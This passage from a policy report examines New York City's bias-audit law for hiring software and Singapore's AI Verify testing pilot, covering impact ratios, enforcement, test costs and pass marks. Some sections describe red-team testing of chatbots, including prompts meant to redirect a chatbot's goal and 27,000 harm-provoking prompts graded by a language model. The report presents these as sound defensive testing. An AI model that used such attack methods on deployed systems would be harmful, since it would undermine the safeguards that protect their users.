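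Missing information about applicants is an even more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some of the people the tool had assessed. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that everyone whose group was unknown belonged to the same group. Suppose the retailer's tool selected 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.90, and another 40 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 140, or 0.32, and the ratio would be:

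0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64

If the tool had selected all 40, the ratio would be 1.21. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in the audits that disclosed the numbers could really be below 0.8. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. The true share is probably closer to 28%, but even then many audits cannot show whether a tool passes the four-fifths rule.

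### A law without a pass mark

Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. But American discrimination lawyers already use the city's formula, so people compare the results with their usual benchmark of 0.8.

The four-fifths rule comes from federal guidelines, but it isn't the legal definition of discrimination. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 may be able to justify its hiring process by showing that it selects for skills the job requires, and an employer with a ratio of 0.85 can still lose a lawsuit.

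The rule also ignores sample size. In the retailer's original audit, the tool selected 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.70. To see whether chance could explain the gap, a statistician divides the difference between the rates by its typical random variation. With n people in each group and a combined selection rate of 0.255, that is:

z = (0.30 − 0.21) / √(0.255 × 0.745 × 2/n)

The z value is 1.46 with 100 people per group and 4.62 with 1,000. The table shows how often a tool that treated men and women alike would produce a gap at least this wide.

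| People in each group | How often chance alone produces a gap this wide | Plausible range for the true ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 7 | 0.43 to 1.14 |
| 200 | 1 in 26 | 0.50 to 0.99 |
| 500 | 1 in 900 | 0.56 to 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 250,000 | 0.60 to 0.82 |

The published ratio would be 0.70 in all four audits. With 1,000 people per group, the retailer can be confident that its tool selects women less often, but it can't quite rule out a true ratio just above 0.8.

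Real audits contain much smaller groups, because auditors have to combine sex with race. In an example from the City of New York, the tool selected seven of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. In another of the city's examples, the ratio for 12 Asian women is 0.33.

Comparing every group with the most successful one makes this worse, because the most successful small group is often just the luckiest. Suppose a tool ignores sex and race and gives everyone a 50% chance of a high score. With 14 groups of 12 people, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one group will have nine or more high scorers. A group with six high scorers would then have a ratio of 0.67 or lower, and the tool would appear to fail the four-fifths rule although it treated everyone the same.

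The city lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This removes some of the least reliable ratios, but as a result the audits seldom show how tools treat Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 20% of the ratios were missing for this reason.

### How many tools fail?

The results of the two studies of published audits seem to conflict on how often tools fall short. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits.

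Most of the difference comes from what they counted. If each ratio has a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, and an audit contains 23 independent ratios, the chance that at least one is below 0.8 is:

1 − (377/386)^23 ≈ 0.42

So both studies could be describing much the same tools. The later study covered many more audits. All the low ratios it found came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined, rather than from comparing men and women overall. The groups in those comparisons are smaller, so chance has more influence.

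More than half of the published audits contain a low ratio, so some employers clearly do publish unflattering results. Wright and colleagues thought their figures fitted the suspicion that employers publish only good ones, because auditors had told Groves's team that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Some employers may hold back only their worst results, such as a low ratio based on thousands of applicants, which would be much harder to dismiss as chance.

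### The fine and the lawsuit

An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts separately, so Wright and colleagues calculated a theoretical maximum of:

$1,500 × 365 = $547,500 a year

The settlement they cite, over software that rejected older applicants, was smaller, at $365,000. An audit under Local Law 144 wouldn't have exposed that software's age bias, because the law doesn't cover age. But a class action by thousands of applicants could cost far more than either amount, and the employer would have to pay its lawyers even if it won.

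The more important difference is in how likely each one is. Suppose an employer thinks it has a 1% chance of paying the maximum fine. Its expected penalty is $5,475 a year. Publishing a bad audit would cancel out that saving if it raised the chance of a $365,000 settlement by just 1.5 percentage points:

0.015 × $365,000 = $5,475

This excludes the auditor's fee. The employer can also do the audit and keep the results private, which lets it learn about the problem without alerting applicants' lawyers. It would still risk the fine, and a court could demand the results. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues know of an employer that took down a report showing low ratios for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in the city.

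A larger fine would give employers that admit the law applies to them a stronger reason to publish their audits. It would also give every employer a stronger reason to decide that its tool is out of scope, unless somebody checked those decisions.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had enforced the hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025, and called the enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

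According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these 32 were companies known to have published audits, taken from lists by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, rather than a sample of the city's employers. The potential violations concerned matters such as the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence and the data. Many of the employers that tried to comply may therefore have done it badly, but the review doesn't show how many others should have published an audit and didn't.

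The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received only two about hiring tools in the period, according to Hoodline (2026). Few applicants would know that software had rejected them, so the low number doesn't mean that they were satisfied. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaint line, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

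DCWP responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of published audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt's firm also reported this refusal, even though it sells these audits and so benefits if employers expect tougher enforcement.

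The city's approach has since become more aggressive. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency with more money, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. In October 2026 Levine told the city that his AI strategy would emphasise enforcing existing laws, as The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported.

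The rules themselves have changed less. The consumer protection chapter of DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), where the hiring rules belong, covers hidden fees, subscriptions and funeral prices but not hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how such tools affect employees. When Cunningham and Witt (2026) reviewed the law for the Washington Legal Foundation in August, they still singled out the Comptroller's report among New York developments.

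### Why so few audits?

Of the 26 employers that completed Wright and colleagues' survey, 23 gave the explanation that the law didn't apply to them. Many were probably right, since plenty of employers either don't let software rank applicants or pay little attention to the ranking. But the researchers had emailed 387 employers, and any that were knowingly breaking the law had good reason not to reply.

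Honest exemptions are also hard to tell from evasion. A retailer that reduces the weight of the score from 40% to 35% has followed the rule and may have made its hiring a little less automated. Its website would look identical to that of a retailer that evaded the rule by changing the weights on paper while its recruiters still worked down the ranking from the top. A published audit doesn't prove that an employer is in scope either, since one employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law didn't cover its tool.

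Auditors have described carrying out audits that were not published. These audits can't be the main explanation unless auditors have had far more clients than the published reports suggest. Gerchick and colleagues identified only 11 auditing organisations in their collection.

At least one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York City in order to comply, though it still used them elsewhere. This is a success if the tools were discriminating and the recruiters who replaced them are fairer, but nobody has to audit recruiters. It also shows that a legal duty to audit can reduce the number of unaudited systems without leading to more audits.

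The most likely explanation for most of the missing audits is that employers either had no covered tool or decided that theirs wasn't covered, because that decision was legal or nearly legal, cost nothing and was almost impossible to disprove. It is not known how many decided honestly. DCWP could check these decisions by asking a recruiter to show how she works through a day's applications, and it has agreed to use such interviews and demonstrations where appropriate. If she opens the list sorted by score and stops after the first 20 names, the employer needs an audit, whatever weights it has written down.

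## Test projects: what they cost and what increased use

Singapore's test project was voluntary, unlike New York's compulsory audits. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, began pairing organisations that had generative AI applications with companies that specialise in testing them. Participants published how they tested, and several also reported the hours spent, which makes the project one of the few sources of actual figures on how long testing takes.

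### How the pilot worked

The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 17 applications and 16 testing firms. Some organisations chose their own tester, and the foundation matched the rest with one. Each tester had to be independent of whoever built or deployed the application, and had to test the whole application, not only the language model inside it. Nine applications were in full use, seven were open to a limited group and one was still in testing.

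The 17 organisations in the pilot were all classed as deployers, but five were vendors with products intended for business customers. One of them, MIND Interview, makes software for screening job candidates, like the product the retailer bought. The other 12, including banks, a hospital and an airport, had deployed the applications themselves.

Most participants worried about wrong or incomplete answers, but their specific concerns depended on the product. The makers of a fact-checking service feared that scammers would trick it into labelling a fraudulent message as genuine. A company with a customer service chatbot for Malaysia wanted to know whether the chatbot would offend religious or racial sensitivities.

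Ready-made tests were of limited use for such questions. Testers used standard benchmarks on five of the applications, mainly for general risks such as toxic content. They more often simulated conversations with unusual users or wrote test questions for the particular application.

### One hospital's test, from risk to result

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, built an application that reads reports on a patient's colonoscopy and tissue samples. It extracts eight key facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends follow-up according to American guidelines. The hospital hoped to use it widely without a person checking every summary. The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes a test of whether that would be safe.

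The hospital identified two main risks: the application could get a fact wrong or depart from the guidelines. Either could harm a patient and expose the hospital to legal claims. A popular open-source tool already scored the summaries automatically, but the hospital didn't know how well the scores reflected expert judgement. Such scores can give every fact equal weight. A summary that got seven of the eight facts right would then score 88%, even if the wrong fact was the number of polyps and the error made the recommendation wrong.

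Hospital staff and medical experts prepared about 100 old reports with the correct facts and recommendations. SoftServe, a consulting company, wrote scripts to compare these with the application's answers. It also turned the guidelines into code to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts the application had extracted.

The accuracy scores are confidential, but SoftServe disclosed that the application sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. This can happen when other facts support the same recommendation. For example, a patient with many polyps might need an early return visit whatever the size of the largest one. Checking only the recommendations would have missed these errors. SoftServe's code also left out some unusual cases, so a few apparent mistakes may have been faults in the test.

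SoftServe suggested that the application quote the passage behind each fact and send uncertain cases to a person. The case study ends without a decision on whether to make these changes or to stop checking summaries by hand. The hospital had built the application itself and wanted to test it, but according to the case study, regular testing would be difficult. The hospital would have to do substantial work to connect the test to its software, or ask users to carry out extra steps.

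A hundred reports is also a small sample for this decision. If the application got 95 of them right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 89% to 98% (a 95% confidence interval). If it got 950 right out of 1,000, the range would narrow to between 93% and 96%. SoftServe suggested 1,000 examples for predicting accuracy in real use.

### Hours and computing bills

The hospital and SoftServe reported spending about 30 hours in total. That includes designing the test, writing the code and analysing the results, so it probably leaves out much of the experts' labelling. If an expert needed ten minutes to label each report, labelling 1,000 reports would take 167 hours, more than five times the reported total.

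Other participants reported their own hours separately from the tester's. The table also includes figures from the foundation's case studies *FinMate* (2025), on an assistant for money-laundering investigators, and *AskMax* (2025), on Changi Airport's chatbot. The two banks' figures come from *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025), on Standard Chartered, and *Internal GenAI Chatbot* (2025), on UOB.

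| Application | Owner's hours | Tester's hours | Computing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital report summariser | about 30, including the tester's | included | minimal |
| Money-laundering assistant | 30 | 120 | about S$290 |
| Airport chatbot (attack tests only) | 50, plus about a week from its developer | 50 | not given |
| Standard Chartered's email writer | 100 | 520 | a few hundred dollars |
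| UOB's internal chatbot | 80 | 520 | "immaterial" |

Computing was a tiny part of the cost. Suppose everyone's time on the money-laundering assistant cost S$80 an hour. The labour would come to:

(30 + 120) × S$80 = S$12,000

The computing bill of S$290 would add about 2%. A sponsor supplied the language model free, but paying the market price would have added only about US$6 to the bill, according to the case study.

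At the same hourly rate, the Standard Chartered test would cost nearly S$50,000, and a consultancy would probably charge more. The hours aren't enough to work out what a deployer would pay, because some testers worked for free. Ten testers also used their own proprietary platforms, and the costs in the table don't include licences for them.

PwC tested both banks' applications and reported 520 hours for each, which is unusually high. Many participants needed between 50 and 100 hours over two to four weeks, according to the pilot's main report. PwC's figure equals exactly 13 forty-hour weeks, so it may be planned time rather than a count of hours worked.

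Some of the banks' extra effort had little to do with AI. Standard Chartered and PwC had to get through internal risk reviews and agree a contract before they could start. At UOB, PwC couldn't see staff's actual questions for confidentiality reasons, so it wrote similar ones about ten companies. Somebody then had to enter them by hand into a separate copy of the chatbot. After 600 hours of work, the bank had results for a simulation of its daily use.

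### Why test data takes so much work

Thirteen of the 17 participants had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. The next most common problems, such as slow connections and confidentiality, each affected five. The retailer's missing group labels are an example of this trouble with test data, but an organisation can have all the labels it needs for a fairness test and still lack the correct answers it needs to test its chatbot.

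The makers of the anti-money-laundering assistant had no client data they could use, so their tester, Resaro, created 400 cases for the assistant to summarise and 300 questions for it to answer. Some cases contained deliberate errors, such as a customer with a negative age. To make the test data realistic, the testers had to understand how the product's database was structured. Standard Chartered began with 20 invented customers and needed people who knew about wealth management to create more.

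Software can help once an expert has provided a starting point. Fourtitude, which made the Malaysian chatbot, wrote 68 prompts on sensitive topics. The testing firm AIDX combined each prompt with ten methods of attack, such as trying to redirect the chatbot to a different goal, to produce 680 tests. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot* (2025) lists about 11 days of work on the project, including one day to run the first round of tests.

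Automatic generation works less well when small differences in a question change the right answer. *Grounding Legal Research*, Resaro's report on a 2026 test of a Singaporean legal research tool, warns that general-purpose synthetic data misses failures a lawyer would catch immediately. Its example is an old case that a newer decision has replaced. The correct answers can therefore go out of date, so somebody has to keep checking them even if the model never changes.

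### The second test should be cheaper

Much of the work on a first test doesn't need repeating. The airport's second tester, Guardrails AI, used automatic judges to look for invented facts, toxic language and unnecessary refusals. The judges needed three or four rounds of adjustment before they applied the airport's criteria properly. After that, the company could rerun the whole test with one click.

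If the vendor of the money-laundering assistant reran its test after 12 model updates a year, the computing would cost at most:

12 × S$290 = S$3,480

People would still have to investigate the failures. If that took ten hours each time, it would add 120 hours a year, as many as Resaro spent on the original test. This estimate assumes the software keeps working. During the airport project, the testing firm PRISM Eval had to rewrite the scripts it was using when it upgraded its platform.

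Repeating a test takes much less work than the first run only if a program can send questions to the application. At UOB, where people entered the questions by hand, a second test could take almost as much work as the first. The testing firm Asenion met the same obstacle in 2026 when it examined a hiring assistant made by impress.ai. According to the AI Verify Foundation's summary, the developers hadn't originally designed the assistant for testing, so Asenion had to write extra code to reach its main feature through the ordinary login. A deployer that buys such a product could avoid some of this work by asking for a connection for automated testing in the contract.

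AI agents may take over some of this work. Google and Singaporean government agencies spent about four months testing them on tasks that included checking the quality of government digital services. Rajah & Tann Asia's *AI Agents Sandbox* (2026) reports strong potential for automation and risks to privacy and security.

### Choosing a pass mark

PRISM Eval sent the airport's chatbot about 27,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. Reading the replies at one minute each would have taken 450 hours, so a language model graded them instead, from −2 (a complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information). The testers counted any grade of 3 or higher as a failure.

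That rule determined whether a single reply failed. There was no accepted standard for how well a public chatbot should resist attack, so the airport judged the overall results against its own expectations of quality. PRISM Eval also compared the chatbot with ordinary language models, but acknowledged that the comparison was limited because the chatbot had filters and a store of airport information that the models lacked.

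AIDX made a similar comparison for Fourtitude by running the same attacks on the chatbot and on the language model underneath it. Suppose the model gives 20 unacceptable replies in 100 and the chatbot gives five. The chatbot's safeguards have helped, but Fourtitude still has to decide whether five is few enough. It also has to decide which replies are unacceptable, and that can depend on local law and culture. Refusing every question about religion would reduce offensive replies but make the chatbot less useful.

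Standard Chartered and PwC turned the bank's existing instructions to its email writer into a checklist and measured the percentage of requirements that each draft met. A bank can test against such a checklist without waiting for an industry standard. However, a high overall score can hide a serious failure. If one of 20 requirements forbids promising a return on an investment, a draft that breaks only that rule still scores 95%, so a requirement like that needs its own pass mark of 100%.

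Asenion compared the hiring assistant's results with thresholds set in advance to reflect regulations and the company's tolerance for risk. The case management company had no such thresholds for its chatbot. Resaro prefers a five-level scale to pass or fail, according to Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance*. A scale gives managers more detail, but they still have to choose the lowest level they would accept.

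Testers can use a legal benchmark for bias in hiring. MIND Interview's tester used invented candidates to calculate impact ratios by sex, race and both combined, much as New York requires. The company could then compare these ratios with the four-fifths rule, although that rule has faults.

A strict pass mark also requires a large test. One of the founders of Guardrails AI writes in the pilot's main report that it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence. This is too optimistic. If the replies are independent, the chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 is:

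1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63

Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts. Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred, which is enough to find common errors but not to rule out rare ones.

### Did the pilot lead to more testing?

After the pilot, the foundation opened a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. By May 2026 the two had supported tests of 30 applications, including 13 from the latest group, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). So the pilot tested 17 applications in about four months, and the sandbox tested 13 in about ten. The slower pace may not mean that interest fell, because the sandbox accepts only applications that the foundation expects to learn something new from.

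Three of the original 17 organisations returned. The AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists Changi General Hospital, Fourtitude and the technology company NCS in both years, each with a different tester the second time. The hospital came back with a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about clinical guidelines, and NCS with one that gives career advice. They evidently thought testing was worth repeating on new products, but this doesn't show that they retested the old ones after each update.

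A fourth participant, the health technology agency Synapxe, announced in *AI Accelerate 2025* (2025) that it had signed a memorandum with its tester, AIDX, though a memorandum is only a statement of intent. Other participants may have continued testing privately, so four out of 17 is a minimum for continued interest and doesn't measure how long use lasted.

The programme addresses several possible causes of non-use. It gives deployers free guidance, introduces them to testers and lets them publicise their efforts. It also offers some protection to organisations that fear bad results. Under the rules in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), results stay with the tester and the organisation, and the organisation can keep regulators out of the project. In 2025 the foundation was working on a subsidy for testers' fees.

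Everyone received much the same package and there was no comparison group, so nobody can tell which part mattered or whether the participants would have tested anyway. The foundation could find out by offering the subsidy to a random half of applicants and checking a year later how many in each half were still testing.

### Sharing the cost of a test

Independent hospitals have no group to share the work of testing with, but a specialist tester can spread some of its costs over many customers. AIDX worked on six of the 30 Singaporean applications and could reuse its platform on each, but it couldn't reuse prompts about Malaysian religious sensitivities to test a health service's chatbot. AI Verify Foundation (2025) concluded from Synapxe's test that fixed or universal test sets are inadequate for real applications.

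Deployers might also struggle to tell a good tester from a bad one. Singapore announced an accreditation scheme for testers in May 2026 to help with this, but the scheme is too new to have shown whether accreditation persuades more deployers to hire a tester.

Buyers could save even more if vendors tested each product once and gave every customer the results, which a large buyer could require in its contracts. If 40 customers shared the S$12,000 cost of a test, each would pay S$300. In *AILuminate Global Assurance* (2026), MLCommons, a group that publishes AI benchmarks, describes its plan for a simple risk label to help with purchasing decisions.

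However, a shared test may not fit the buyer. When an automated interviewer sold by the vendor Eightfold was audited, there were too few past interviews to compare results by race, so language models played the candidates, whose race was indicated only by their names. According to BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2026), these interviews may differ from real ones. The test can reveal whether the software reacts to a name, but not how it treats a particular retailer's applicants, who may also differ in how they speak and what jobs they have held.

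Organisations can also save effort by testing only where the risk justifies it. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) reported that the Australian government tried out a draft assessment form in 21 agencies in late 2024. The form has 11 sections, but an official who rates every risk as low can ask a senior manager for approval after the third, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*. This spares low-risk projects unnecessary paperwork, but it also gives busy officials a reason to rate the risks as low, much as New York's rules give employers a reason to decide that their software is out of scope.

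None of these schemes has yet produced evidence as good as Facebook's counts of repairs before and after it moved scanner warnings into code review.

### Who volunteered, and what changed

The pilot's participants were unusual among deployers in having working applications, spare staff and enough confidence to let an outsider look for faults. Pratt, in *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust*, reports that testing companies see little demand from deployers for independent checks, and least of all for monitoring after release. These companies want more business, so they may have a reason to overstate the problem, but their account is consistent with the small number of participants in Singapore.

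The volunteers' difficulties probably still apply to others. If a major bank struggled to find test data even with PwC's help, a retailer with two analysts is unlikely to find it easier. The hours the volunteers spent are harder to generalise from. A simple shop chatbot should take less work to test than a bank's email writer, but a first-time deployer without a specialist might waste many hours on a poor test.

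The pilot provides little evidence on whether testing changed decisions. The foundation never asked to see the results, which may have made organisations more willing to take part but prevents outsiders from checking what the organisations did next. The airport planned an initial test, a round of improvements and a follow-up test, and it changed its testing priorities when simulated conversations revealed recurring patterns, but the case study gives no before-and-after scores. PwC calls its findings on Standard Chartered's email writer a foundation for "informed decision-making" but doesn't name a decision. The case studies of the hospital, the airport and the two banks don't mention anyone delaying or withdrawing a product because of test results.

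Resaro's test of an AI system for reading chest X-rays, which was not one of the pilot's 17 applications, had a clearer use. *Evaluating the Performance & Robustness of an AI System for Chest X-ray* describes how the company used the results to advise decision-makers on the system's threshold, the score above which it flags an X-ray. A lower threshold catches more disease but also flags more healthy patients. Anyone who uses the system has to set a threshold, so the results applied to a decision that had to be made anyway.
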